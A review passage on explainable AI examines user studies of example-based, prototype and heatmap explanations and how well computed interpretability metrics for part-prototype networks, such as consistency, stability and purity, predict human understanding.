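Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared experts and non-experts on the same task. They gave 136 people a short bird identification test and used the scores to split them into 83 experts, who averaged 84 percent, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39 percent. The researchers had tried to recruit people who knew something about birds, so the non-experts probably knew more than typical online workers.

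Each participant identified 12 birds from CUB, first alone and then with an AI's prediction and an explanation. Some participants received a sentence describing the bird, and others received the three training photographs that were most similar to the new one according to the model. These were whole photographs with no marked parts, so neither explanation used part-prototypes.

The AI was right about six of the birds and wrong about the other six. In each group of six, three explanations were correct and three were incorrect. Incorrect sentences misdescribed the predicted species, and incorrect sets of photographs included at least two photographs of other species.

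The paper reports accuracy with the AI and the gain over working alone, from which the unaided figures below follow.

| Group and explanation | Alone | With AI | With AI and correct explanations | With AI and incorrect explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, text | 48.2% | 56.9% | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| Experts, photographs | 45.8% | 55.4% | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| Non-experts, text | 6.3% | 45.8% | 48.8% | 42.9% |
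| Non-experts, photographs | 8.3% | 43.0% | 49.3% | 36.7% |

Incorrect explanations lowered the non-experts' accuracy by about 6 points with text and 13 with photographs. Non-experts could name very few of the birds on their own, so if mismatched photographs made them doubt a correct prediction, they had little knowledge to rely on instead.

Experts had a different weakness. Morrison and colleagues looked at cases in which a person had named the bird correctly before seeing a wrong prediction. Experts kept their correct answer only 29 percent of the time when all three photographs showed the species the AI had wrongly predicted, compared with 57 percent when the photographs showed other species.

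That last condition most resembles a ProtoPNet mistake, which also comes with consistent examples of the wrong bird. In Morrison and colleagues' study, such examples misled even people who had already identified the bird. Marked parts might work better because they could draw a birder's attention to the feature that doesn't fit, but the study didn't test this.

Morrison and colleagues combine the effects of correct and incorrect explanations into a measure they call deception of reliance:

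$$D = \sqrt{(A_C - A_I)^2 + (S_C - S_I)^2}$$

$A$ is the share of initially wrong answers that people correct by adopting a right prediction, and $S$ is the share of initially right answers that they keep despite a wrong prediction. The subscripts $C$ and $I$ stand for correct and incorrect explanations. For experts who saw photographs, the two differences were 0.16 and −0.28, which gives a score of 0.32, compared with 0.26 for non-experts.

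The "deception" score squares the differences, which removes their signs, so it treats helpful and harmful effects alike. The experts' higher score therefore doesn't mean that incorrect explanations harmed them more. Most of their score comes from the −0.28, which means that mismatched photographs helped experts keep their right answers.

Experts working with the AI did better than either the experts or the AI alone, but the AI's 50 percent accuracy was a product of the design. The researchers had chosen equal numbers of right and wrong predictions from a model that was right on 1,609 of 1,864 photographs, or 86.3 percent. Let $a$ be the accuracy of the experts who saw text when the model was right, and $b$ their accuracy when it was wrong. Their overall 56.9 percent means that $a + b = 1.138$. At the model's normal accuracy, they would beat it only if

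$$0.863a + 0.137b > 0.863$$

which requires $a$ to be above about 0.97. They could reject hardly any of the model's correct predictions.

No participant saw a prediction without an explanation, so the gains over working alone may come entirely from the predictions. Baer and colleagues also note that incorrect explanations could have done harm by changing people's trust or reliance rather than their understanding of the model. Differences between users other than expertise matter too. *Imperfections of XAI*, a later paper by the same team that also reports on 136 participants, found that people's cognitive styles affected their decisions with different types of explanation.

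### Familiar and unfamiliar numerals

Birders and non-birders may differ in more than their knowledge of birds. Ford and Keane avoided this problem by testing the same 96 native English speakers on familiar handwritten digits and on unfamiliar numerals from Kannada, a language of southern India. For each image, participants saw a neural network's prediction and three similar training images, then rated whether the prediction was correct. The training images were shown as whole examples, like Morrison and colleagues' photographs, rather than as matched parts.

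Before each half of the study, participants saw a typical image of every numeral. Each half contained 12 right and 9 wrong predictions.

| | Familiar digits | Kannada numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions recognised as right | Nearly 100% | 90% |
| Wrong predictions recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Approximate $d'$ | 3.4 | 1.1 |

The $d'$ values show a large drop in people's ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones. They were calculated here from the published percentages, in the same way as for *HIVE*. Because those percentages leave out neutral answers, the $d'$ values are somewhat too high for both scripts.

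Participants could compare a Kannada numeral with its typical form, but they didn't know how much it could vary before it became a different numeral. Most English readers know that a handwritten 2 can have a loop at the bottom and still be a 2. Three similar examples don't show where one class ends and the next begins. Similarly, a prototype shows one wing of the predicted species, but not how different a wing would have to be to rule that species out.

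Participants rated the examples shown for wrong predictions as slightly more helpful with Kannada numerals (3.71 out of 5) than with familiar digits (3.49), although they caught far fewer of the classifier's mistakes on Kannada. Here too, people's opinions of an explanation didn't reflect how well they did with it.

The study shows that familiarity helps people spot errors, but it doesn't show that familiarity makes explanations more useful, because everyone saw examples. Ford and Keane also describe earlier experiments with digits in which some people saw no examples. People who saw examples still recognised the network's mistakes but rated them as less incorrect, even though they knew digits extremely well.

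### What users of a bird app thought

Of these studies, *Help Me Help the AI* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2022) came closest to showing the same part-prototype explanations to people with different levels of expertise. It reports interviews with 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. The participants ranged from people who knew nothing about birds to ornithologists, and from people who knew nothing about AI to people who worked with it.

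In hour-long video calls in July and August 2022, each participant saw one correct identification and two incorrect ones. The researchers designed four explanations for each identification: a heatmap, similar example photographs, a list of named features with numbers, and prototypes matched to boxed regions of the new photograph. These were mock-ups, because the team had no access to Merlin's model.

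Fourteen of the 20 participants named prototypes as their favourite: four of the seven with little knowledge of birds, five of the six with moderate knowledge and five of the seven with a lot. These groups are too small to show whether preference depends on expertise, but prototypes clearly appealed to more than beginners. People liked seeing the relevant part, and several said the explanations resembled how birders think or teach each other.

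Some participants drew on their knowledge of birds when they complained about the explanations. One, who had been birding for a few years, objected to a prototype of a bird's feet because few species differ in their feet. Another, with extensive knowledge of birds, noticed that a heatmap for a misidentified marsh wren did not highlight the areas that distinguish wrens, such as the white eyebrow. These comments suggest that experts can notice when an explanation relies on the wrong evidence.

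Knowledge of machine learning changed what people asked. Participants who knew about explanation methods asked whether the explanations would reflect how the app really identified birds. Those who knew little about AI tended to find the numbers in the feature lists overwhelming, while some who knew more wanted more technical detail.

The researchers measured opinions rather than accuracy, so the interviews can't show that prototypes would have helped anyone catch more mistakes. The mock-ups may also have been better than real explanations, since people designed the matches instead of a network. One participant worried that a convincing explanation of a misidentification would teach beginners the wrong thing, and another that it would make users "double down" on the mistake.

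### Putting expert knowledge into the explanation

If lay users don't know which features matter, an expert could build that knowledge into the explanation. Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024), in *CoProNN*, asked an entomologist how to tell apart five easily confused species of wild bee. The entomologist suggested concepts such as "fuzzy orange" and "smooth shiny dark brown", which the researchers illustrated using the image generator Stable Diffusion. The explanation shows the user which of these concepts appear to be present, based on the classifier's internal features. The pictures represent whole concepts and are not parts of training photographs.

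In an online study, 41 people saw only the model's predictions, and 34 saw the predictions with explanations. Each person identified ten bees, two of which the model had misclassified.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average correct answers out of 10 | 8.05 | 8.24 |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 29.3% | 23.5% |

Neither group did much better than the score of 8 that someone would get by copying every prediction. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in average scores runs from about −0.5 to +0.9 correct answers. The difference in accepted mistakes, 24 out of 82 against 16 out of 68, could also easily be chance. The data are too weak to support Chiaburu and colleagues' conclusion that explanations help users identify wrong predictions.

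The researchers also excluded anyone with fewer than four correct answers, which could have removed people the explanations had confused. Unlike most studies of expertise, this one has the comparison needed to isolate the effect of an explanation, but it didn't compare bee experts with lay users.

*I-CEE* (Rong, Qian and colleagues, 2023) takes another approach, choosing explanations according to what each person already knows. The user first labels some images, and the system estimates how well they apply each concept that the model relies on. If a person distinguishes objects by colour but ignores shape, the system looks for examples that correct the resulting mistakes and shows them as whole training images with heatmaps. In experiments with 100 people, this helped users predict the model's decisions significantly better than a method that doesn't adapt to individual expertise.

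A part-prototype model could use the same idea by showing a beginner the wren's eyebrow with a label and leaving out the feet. This might make its explanations easier to follow but could also hide evidence that affected the decision.

### Whether experts gain where lay users did not

The poor results in *HIVE* came from lay users. Experts would probably do better, but that alone wouldn't show that prototypes help them, since a birder may catch more of a model's mistakes simply by recognising the bird. To test whether prototypes help, studies again need to compare experts who see them with experts who see only the prediction.

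| Study | Participants | Explanation | Compared levels of subject knowledge | Measured accuracy with the prediction alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallée and colleagues | 6 radiologists | Whole nodules, one for each attribute | No | Yes, on different nodules |
| Song and colleagues | 7 medical students | Prototypes from one-second ECG windows | No | No |
| Morrison and colleagues | 83 experts, 53 non-experts | Text or whole photographs | Yes | No |
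| Ford and Keane | 96 online participants | Whole images | Yes, with two scripts | No |
| Kim and colleagues (bird app) | 20 app users | Mock-ups, including part-prototypes | Yes | No |
| Chiaburu and colleagues | 75 online participants | Generated pictures of concepts | No | Yes |

None of these studies gave lay users and domain experts the same working part-prototype explanations on the same task and measured what the explanations added. The results from whole examples carry over best to part-prototypes where the mechanism is the same. For instance, a consistent set of examples can make a wrong class look plausible whether it shows whole birds or only wings. The effect sizes are unlikely to carry over, because a marked part gives the user information that a whole photograph doesn't. The results for text and named concepts are even less relevant, because those explanations specify what to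 look for.

The available evidence doesn't show that experts will benefit where lay users did not. In the bird study, the AI and its explanations together raised non-experts' accuracy by 35 to 40 points and experts' by 9 to 10, because experts could already identify many of the birds. Neither the radiologists nor the sonographers showed a clear overall gain from prototypes, but those studies were too small to rule out a useful benefit for experts.

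A direct test would need four groups: experts and lay users, each with either predictions alone or predictions and prototypes. Let $G_E$ be the experts' gain from prototypes and $G_L$ the lay users' gain. The claim is that $G_E - G_L$ is above zero. If individual scores have a standard deviation of $s$ and each group has $n$ people, the standard error of this difference is

$$\frac{2s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

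Assuming a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a study would need about 71 people per group, with 142 experts in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points. It would need fewer if it tested each person both with and without prototypes, using different images and varying the order. Birds would be a practical subject because Morrison and colleagues found 83 people they could class as experts, whereas the radiology study had six.

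A study of birders couldn't reuse the tasks from *HIVE* unchanged, because a birder may recognise a species even when its name is hidden. The researchers would need birds that experts sometimes misidentify, and enough images the model gets wrong to score those separately. They should also ask participants what they know about machine learning, since a birder who builds image classifiers might interpret the same prototype differently from one who doesn't.

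## Whether computed scores can stand in for human judgement

Testing prototypes on people takes time, and it is hard to recruit enough experts. A program can score all 2,000 of ProtoPNet's prototypes on every test photograph and produce the same scores each time. Most analyses of these models' interpretability therefore rely on computed metrics, as Davoodi and colleagues observe. Such a metric is a good substitute for a user study only if people understand higher-scoring models better.

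### Consistency and stability

Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) considered user studies such as *HIVE* laborious and subjective, so they proposed two metrics in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*. Consistency measures how many prototypes correspond to the same body part in different photographs. Stability measures how often a prototype still corresponds to the same parts in a noisy copy of the photograph.

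Both metrics use CUB's part labels. For each test photograph of the prototype's class, the program finds the point where the prototype responds most strongly and centres a box of 72 by 72 pixels on it, which covers about a tenth of the image. Let $o_{ij}(x)$ be 1 if part $i$ lies inside prototype $j$'s box in photograph $x$, and 0 otherwise. The share of the class's test photographs $I_j$ in which the box contains the part is

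$$a_{ij} = \frac{1}{|I_j|}\sum_{x \in I_j} o_{ij}(x)$$

A prototype counts as consistent if at least one part reaches a share of 0.8. For a model with $M$ prototypes, the consistency score is

$$S_{\text{con}} = \frac{1}{M}\,\bigl|\{\,j : \max_i a_{ij} \ge 0.8\,\}\bigr|$$

Suppose a model has three woodpecker prototypes, and the program checks each of them in the same ten photographs.

| What the prototype responds to | Photographs in which the box contains each part | Largest share | Consistent |
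|---|---|---|---|
| The head | Beak 9, crown 7, throat 5 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Whichever wing is visible | Back 6, left wing 5, right wing 5 | 0.6 | No |
| Bark under the feet | Left leg 8, tail 4 | 0.8 | Yes |

The head and bark prototypes pass and the wing prototype fails, so the model scores 67 percent. A person might also accept two of the three, but probably the head and the wing. The wing prototype fails because CUB labels left and right wings separately and the birds face both ways. The bark prototype passes because the box happens to include a foot.

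The metric assumes that a named body part is a single concept that people understand, and that a prototype that consistently activates on that part represents that concept. Either assumption could be false. A prototype might respond to red feathers wherever they occur, which a person would understand immediately even though CUB has no label for that region. Another might always activate on the head but respond to an outline that no user would guess.

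For stability, the program adds noise $\xi$ to each photograph and checks whether the box still contains exactly the same parts. Writing $o_j(x)$ for the full list of zeros and ones,

$$S_{\text{sta}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{\bigl|\{\,x \in I_j : o_j(x) = o_j(x+\xi)\,\}\bigr|}{|I_j|}$$

If the noise shifts the woodpecker's head box slightly, so that it no longer includes the throat, that photograph counts as unstable, though a user would hardly notice the change. A prototype that always falls on empty sky is perfectly stable, because its box contains no parts before or after the noise is added. The stability score therefore means little unless the consistency score is also high.

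Across five networks, only 15 to 32 percent of ProtoPNet's prototypes passed the consistency test. Huang and colleagues concluded that most of the prototypes are not interpretable, and blamed the habit of judging models by a few well-chosen pictures.

### Purity and explanation size

Purity, which PIP-Net's designers used, looks only at a prototype's ten most similar image patches and measures how many of them show the same body part. If $T_j$ is the set of ten images those patches come from, and $o_{ij}(x)$ is 1 when the patch from image $x$ shows part $i$, the purity of prototype $j$ is

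$$\text{purity}_j = \max_i \frac{1}{10}\sum_{x \in T_j} o_{ij}(x)$$

Nauta and Seifert cite a purity of up to 93 percent for PIP-Net on CUB.

A pure prototype can still be inconsistent. Suppose a class has 30 photographs, and a prototype matches the beak in its ten best-matching photographs but in only 12 of the other 20. Its purity is 100 percent, but it matches the beak in only 22 of the 30 photographs, or 73 percent, and so fails the consistency test. Purity reflects what users will see only if the ten best matches are representative, but a user sees whatever match the model finds in the photograph at hand, which may be a poor one.

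Explanation size comes in two versions. The global size is the number of prototypes with at least one non-zero weight, and so describes the whole model. The local size describes one decision. A common version counts every prototype whose similarity score $s_i$ exceeds a tenth of the highest score in the photograph:

$$\text{local size} = \bigl|\{\,i : s_i > 0.1\,\max_k s_k\,\}\bigr|$$

In the invented woodpecker example from the start, the three similarity scores were 4.61, 3.04 and 1.61. All three exceed 0.461, so the local size is 3. This includes the sparrow prototype, which counted against the prediction.

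A model with fewer prototypes isn't always easier to follow, although using the number of prototypes as a score assumes that it is. ProtoPool has about a tenth as many prototypes as ProtoPNet, but online workers found its decisions much harder to predict. This is probably because ProtoPool's prototypes can belong to several classes, which a count doesn't show.

### The twelve properties

Nauta and Seifert organise such measures under the Co-12 properties, twelve qualities of a good explanation. Six concern its content: correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity and covariate complexity, which is how hard the features in the explanation are to understand. Three concern its presentation (compactness, composition and confidence), and three concern the user (context, coherence and controllability).

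| Metric | Co-12 property | What it assumes about people |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Covariate complexity | One named body part is one understandable concept |
| Purity | Covariate complexity | The ten best matches are typical of what users see |
| Stability | Continuity | People expect a slightly noisy copy to produce the same match |
| Explanation size | Compactness | Fewer prototypes are easier to follow |

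"Consistency" has two meanings here. As a Co-12 property, it means that the same input always gets the same explanation, even if the model is retrained from a different random start. It can also mean that a prototype matches the same body part in every image. A model could do well on the first and still have prototypes that match the head in one image and the feet in another.

The four metrics cover three of the twelve properties. Some of the others are hard to compute. Nauta and Seifert recommend only user studies for evaluating context, which is whether an explanation suits a particular user's needs. They also advise supplementing purity with user studies or visual inspection, since a meaningful prototype may represent a colour or texture that the dataset doesn't label.

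### What a larger set of metrics added

Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, went furthest in measuring the Co-12 properties with computed scores. They calculated 22 metrics, 13 of them new, for ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, all using ResNet-50, and released the code as the QuanProto library. The metrics cover five of the twelve properties, and no users took part.

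Several of the new metrics test whether the region highlighted in an explanation contains everything the similarity score depends on. The program draws a box around that region, adds noise to the rest of the photograph and measures how much the model's responses change. If the similarity score fell from 4.61 to 3.69, for instance, the relative change would be 20 percent, which would mean the score also depended on something outside the box. By these measures, the highlighted regions were most accurate for PIP-Net and least accurate for ProtoPool.

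The compactness results on CUB show how much the usual ten-row display leaves out.

| Model | Accuracy | Prototypes in the model | Active in an average photograph | Negative weights per positive weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 2,000 | 1,348 | 0.25 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 205 | 168 | 0.54 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0% | 858 | 68 | 0 |

Schlinge and colleagues also tried the pruning step that ProtoPNet's designers recommend for removing background prototypes. It removed about 108 of the 2,000 prototypes, and accuracy fell by a point, but the remaining prototypes overlapped the background about as much as before. A designer who saw only the shorter list might have thought the explanations had improved.

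They concluded that PIP-Net was the most interpretable of the three models, but when they looked at the pictures, they had much the same trouble with all of them. They could often guess what a prototype meant from one photograph, until they saw that the nearest training image didn't match. PIP-Net's lead also depends on the images. On NICO, a set of animal photographs with ten classes, about 71 of its prototypes were active in an average photograph, compared with 16 for ProtoPNet and 3 for ProtoPool.

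Their consistency score is not comparable with Huang's, because it averages over the body parts instead of taking the largest share. Suppose one prototype's box always contains the beak and nothing else, while another's contains each of five parts in half of the photographs. If the score averages these shares over all 15 parts, the first prototype scores 1/15, or 7 percent, and the second, though vaguer, scores 2.5/15, or 17 percent. The paper doesn't explain how it normalises the shares, and another choice would give other results, so a reader can't tell from the name "consistency" what a high score means.

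### Metric scores beside human percentages

Five models appear in both Huang's benchmark and the 2023 user study by Davoodi and colleagues. The metric scores below are for ResNet-34, the closest of Huang's networks to the ResNet-18 that Davoodi and colleagues used.

| Model | Consistency | Stability | Prototypes people accepted | Matches people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 53.3% | 65.4% | 95.2% | 43.0% |
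| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9% | 57.0% | 60.3% | 35.0% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4% | 57.6% | 61.1% | 31.7% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1% | 53.8% | 65.5% | 40.4% |
| ProtoTree | 10.0% | 21.6% | 89.6% | 35.0% |

TesNet ranks first in every column. The other four models rank in exactly the opposite order by consistency as by accepted prototypes. Across all five models, consistency has a rank correlation of 0 with accepted prototypes and 0.5 with matches. With only five models, only a perfect correlation would be significant in a two-sided test, so these data neither establish a link nor rule one out.

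Some of the disagreement arises because workers judged each prototype in a single picture, whereas consistency depends on where it lands in many. A ProtoTree prototype can look sensible in one picture but land on different parts of the object in others. The metric may also put ProtoTree at a disadvantage, since the formula is designed for prototypes that each belong to one class, and a prototype still has a strongest response somewhere in a picture even when the tree classifies it as absent.

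People's acceptance of matches is more comparable to consistency, because both concern what happens in a new photograph. But twice as many of ProtoPool's prototypes as ProtoPNet's count as consistent under the metric, while people accepted more of ProtoPNet's matches. The gap in acceptance was almost 9 points, which is probably more than chance.

The difference in networks is unlikely to be the reason, because Huang tested five networks and the consistency order was the same on all of them. The difference in images matters more. Huang's scores are for birds only, while the human percentages also include large animals and cars, and that study's ProtoPool was right less than half the time on cars. Davoodi and colleagues also showed only the prototypes that mattered most to each decision, whereas Huang counted them all. A fair comparison would apply both tests to the same trained models and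 the same birds.

Huang and colleagues report that consistency and stability tend to rise with accuracy, and they welcome this as a sign that a model can do well on all three. On ResNet-34, the five models rank in the same order on consistency as on accuracy. This could mean that more accurate models are easier to understand, but consistency may mostly reflect how well each network learned to recognise birds, and people accepted the prototypes of the least accurate model, ProtoTree, almost as often as TesNet's.

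*DisParQ* (October 2026) reports both purity scores and a human test for the same three methods. On CUB, purity was 54.5 percent for DisParQ, 16.1 percent for CFM, and 37.3 or 47.0 percent for PIP-Net, depending on whether its training included species labels. In the finding task, participants' accuracy was 65.0 percent with DisParQ, 63.6 percent with PIP-Net and 50.0 percent with CFM. CFM was weakest on both measures, but DisParQ's sizeable lead over PIP-Net in purity almost disappeared in participants' accuracy.

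Purity did agree with participants' ratings of consistency, which were higher for DisParQ's bird prototypes than for PIP-Net's. A metric can therefore predict how consistent a prototype looks without predicting whether a person can use it. PIP-Net's purity here is also far below the 93 percent reported earlier with a different underlying network, which is a reason for caution when comparing scores across papers.

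*Personalized Interpretability* (June 2025) uses both purity and a study of 54 people, 18 each for birds, cars and pets. The researchers ran the study because they consider inconsistency in natural photographs subjective. But they showed participants only the ten most suspicious prototypes for each dataset, so the results can't show how well purity predicts human judgement in general.

Other designers have adopted the metrics as targets. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) measures prototype quality by Huang's two scores and reports gains in consistency of 4 to 9 points over earlier models on four networks. Huang and colleagues used their own scores to show that their new model beat its rivals, reaching 70.6 percent on ResNet-34. Users can learn little from either gain until someone finds out how many points of consistency make a difference people notice.

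### Direct tests, mostly with heatmaps

Most studies that directly test the link between metrics and human performance have used heatmaps. *HIVE* tested three metrics for GradCAM. Two are versions of the "pointing game", which measure whether the heatmap's peak, or most of its energy, falls on the labelled object. The third measures how much the highlighted area overlaps the object. The scores had almost no correlation with participants' confidence in the predictions in the agreement task, and no meaningful relationship with the classes participants chose in the distinction task.

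The failure makes sense because a heatmap that covers the whole bird gets a good score for location but doesn't show what sets one species apart, which participants needed to know. Huang's consistency score has a similar weakness, since a prototype can score well by landing on the wing whether or not the wing distinguishes the species.

Baer and colleagues describe two other studies with similar findings. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores*, found no relationship between computed metrics and how well people and a classifier performed together. Participants often succeeded even when heatmaps were badly placed, probably because they recognised the object themselves. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, had people study heatmaps alongside a model's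 answers and then predict its answers for new images. More faithful heatmaps didn't clearly lead to better predictions, and on some datasets they were associated with worse ones.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the metric. Some methods also produced more scattered or complicated heatmaps than others, and the methods' metric scores were often close together. A faithful heatmap might have done badly because it looked messy.

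### Changing correctness on purpose

Baer and colleagues (March 2026) avoided this problem by varying the explanation's correctness directly while keeping its appearance the same. They recruited 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree and showed them plots of an artificial time series. For each plot, a simulated AI used one stretch of 30 of the 200 time points and chose class A if it contained a peak and class B if it contained a valley. Random wiggles produced other peaks and valleys of about the same size, so participants needed the explanation to know where to look.

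The explanation was a heatmap over part of the plot. One group saw it in exactly the right place. For the other three, the researchers shifted it so that only 85, 70 or 55 percent of it covered the relevant stretch. At 70 percent, the heatmap missed 9 of the 30 relevant points and covered 9 irrelevant ones instead. Even a correctly placed heatmap didn't reveal the answer, because it showed which part of the plot the AI used but not whether the shape there was a peak or a valley.

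The table gives accuracy on the 20 predictions after practice, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Participants | Predictions that were right | Participants who described the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was 14.6 points lower at 70 percent than at 100 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 7 to 22 points), and it did not fall significantly further at 55 percent. The 6.6-point drop at 85 percent was inconclusive, because the true drop could be as large as 15 points or there could be none.

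At 70 percent, the average was already within 5 points of guessing, so it could hardly fall further. This explains the plateau more simply than the interpretation of Baer and colleagues, who propose a threshold somewhere between 100 and 70 percent below which further errors hardly matter. The data show that a moderately misplaced heatmap was nearly useless for this task, but not that people tolerate errors beyond some point.

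The averages also combine very different individual results. With fully correct heatmaps, only 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80 percent of the predictions right, and many of the rest stayed close to chance. When the heatmaps were 70 or 55 percent correct, nobody got more than 75 percent of the predictions right. So worse explanations mostly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI.

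Participants who predicted well did not always describe the rule. Of those 23 successful participants, 12 described the peaks and valleys, 9 described a different pattern, such as a trend, and 2 reported no pattern. Some may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words, since abstract curves are hard to describe. In the 85 percent group, 9 of the 17 people who did describe the rule still scored below 80 percent, perhaps because a misplaced heatmap sometimes highlighted the wrong part of the curve.

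People's sense of their own understanding was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the group that scored 55 percent, barely better than guessing, 37 percent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Ratings of understanding had a weak to moderate correlation with accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct, and mostly almost no correlation when they were not.

The experiment had no group without a heatmap, so it can't show whether the misplaced heatmaps misled people or just failed to help them. It also tested only one simple rule and one kind of error, whereas a part-prototype explanation gives users more information, including a comparison picture and a tally. Still, the study is the best evidence so far that a change in a metric can affect people a lot in one range and hardly at all in another. A gain of 5 points in consistency or purity could likewise have a large effect on people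 or none, and no one has run the equivalent experiment with prototypes.

### What metrics do better than people

Human studies cost less than the usual argument for metrics suggests. Kim and colleagues paid $70 for one of their GradCAM studies, with 50 people earning $12 an hour. At that rate, 50 people spending the 13.6 minutes that ProtoPNet required would earn about $136. Most of the work is in designing the study and building the pages that participants see, and Kim and colleagues released their code to reduce it. Expert participants, such as radiologists and ornithologists, cost more and are harder to find.

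A better argument for computed scores is that they can cover every concept in a model, whereas participants in the *DisParQ* study rated at most 21 of its prototypes. Scores can also be computed repeatedly. Huang and colleagues calculated ProtoPNet's consistency after each round of training, which would be impractical with online workers, and found that it rose. Anyone with the same model, images and code can check the number, and a designer can find out within a day whether a change helped.

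Metrics can also detect faults that users can't see. When Hoffmann and colleagues altered a photograph so that a head prototype matched the bird's stomach instead, the photograph looked unchanged. A person looking at either explanation alone wouldn't know that a little noise could change it, but a stability test compares the two automatically. Similarly, the noise test used by Schlinge and colleagues can detect when a score depends on pixels outside the box shown to the user, which the user can't tell from the box itself.

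Metrics are therefore most useful for ruling models out. If adding invisible noise to an image moves a prototype's match from one body part to another, there is little point in paying people to study that prototype. A high score is only a reason to test the explanations with people.

### Faithful explanations and clear ones

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what the model computed, and clear if a person can understand it. An explanation can have one quality without the other, and most metrics come closer to measuring one than the other.

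ProtoPNet's complete tally is faithful, but an average photograph activates 1,348 prototypes, too many for a person to read through. A single match can also be shown faithfully and still be hard to understand. Suppose a woodpecker prototype responds to a mixture of red in the cap, the angle of the bill and the texture of the bark behind the bird. An accurate picture would mark specks in all three places, but the user couldn't say what they had in common, and marking them more accurately wouldn't help.

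If the display replaces the specks with a neat box around the red cap, the explanation becomes clear, and almost anyone would conclude that the model recognises the woodpecker by its cap. If the model then meets a woodpecker on a smooth metal pole, the score may fall sharply even though the cap is visible, and the user won't know why. The prototype would still get the highest possible consistency and purity scores as long as the box kept landing on the crown.
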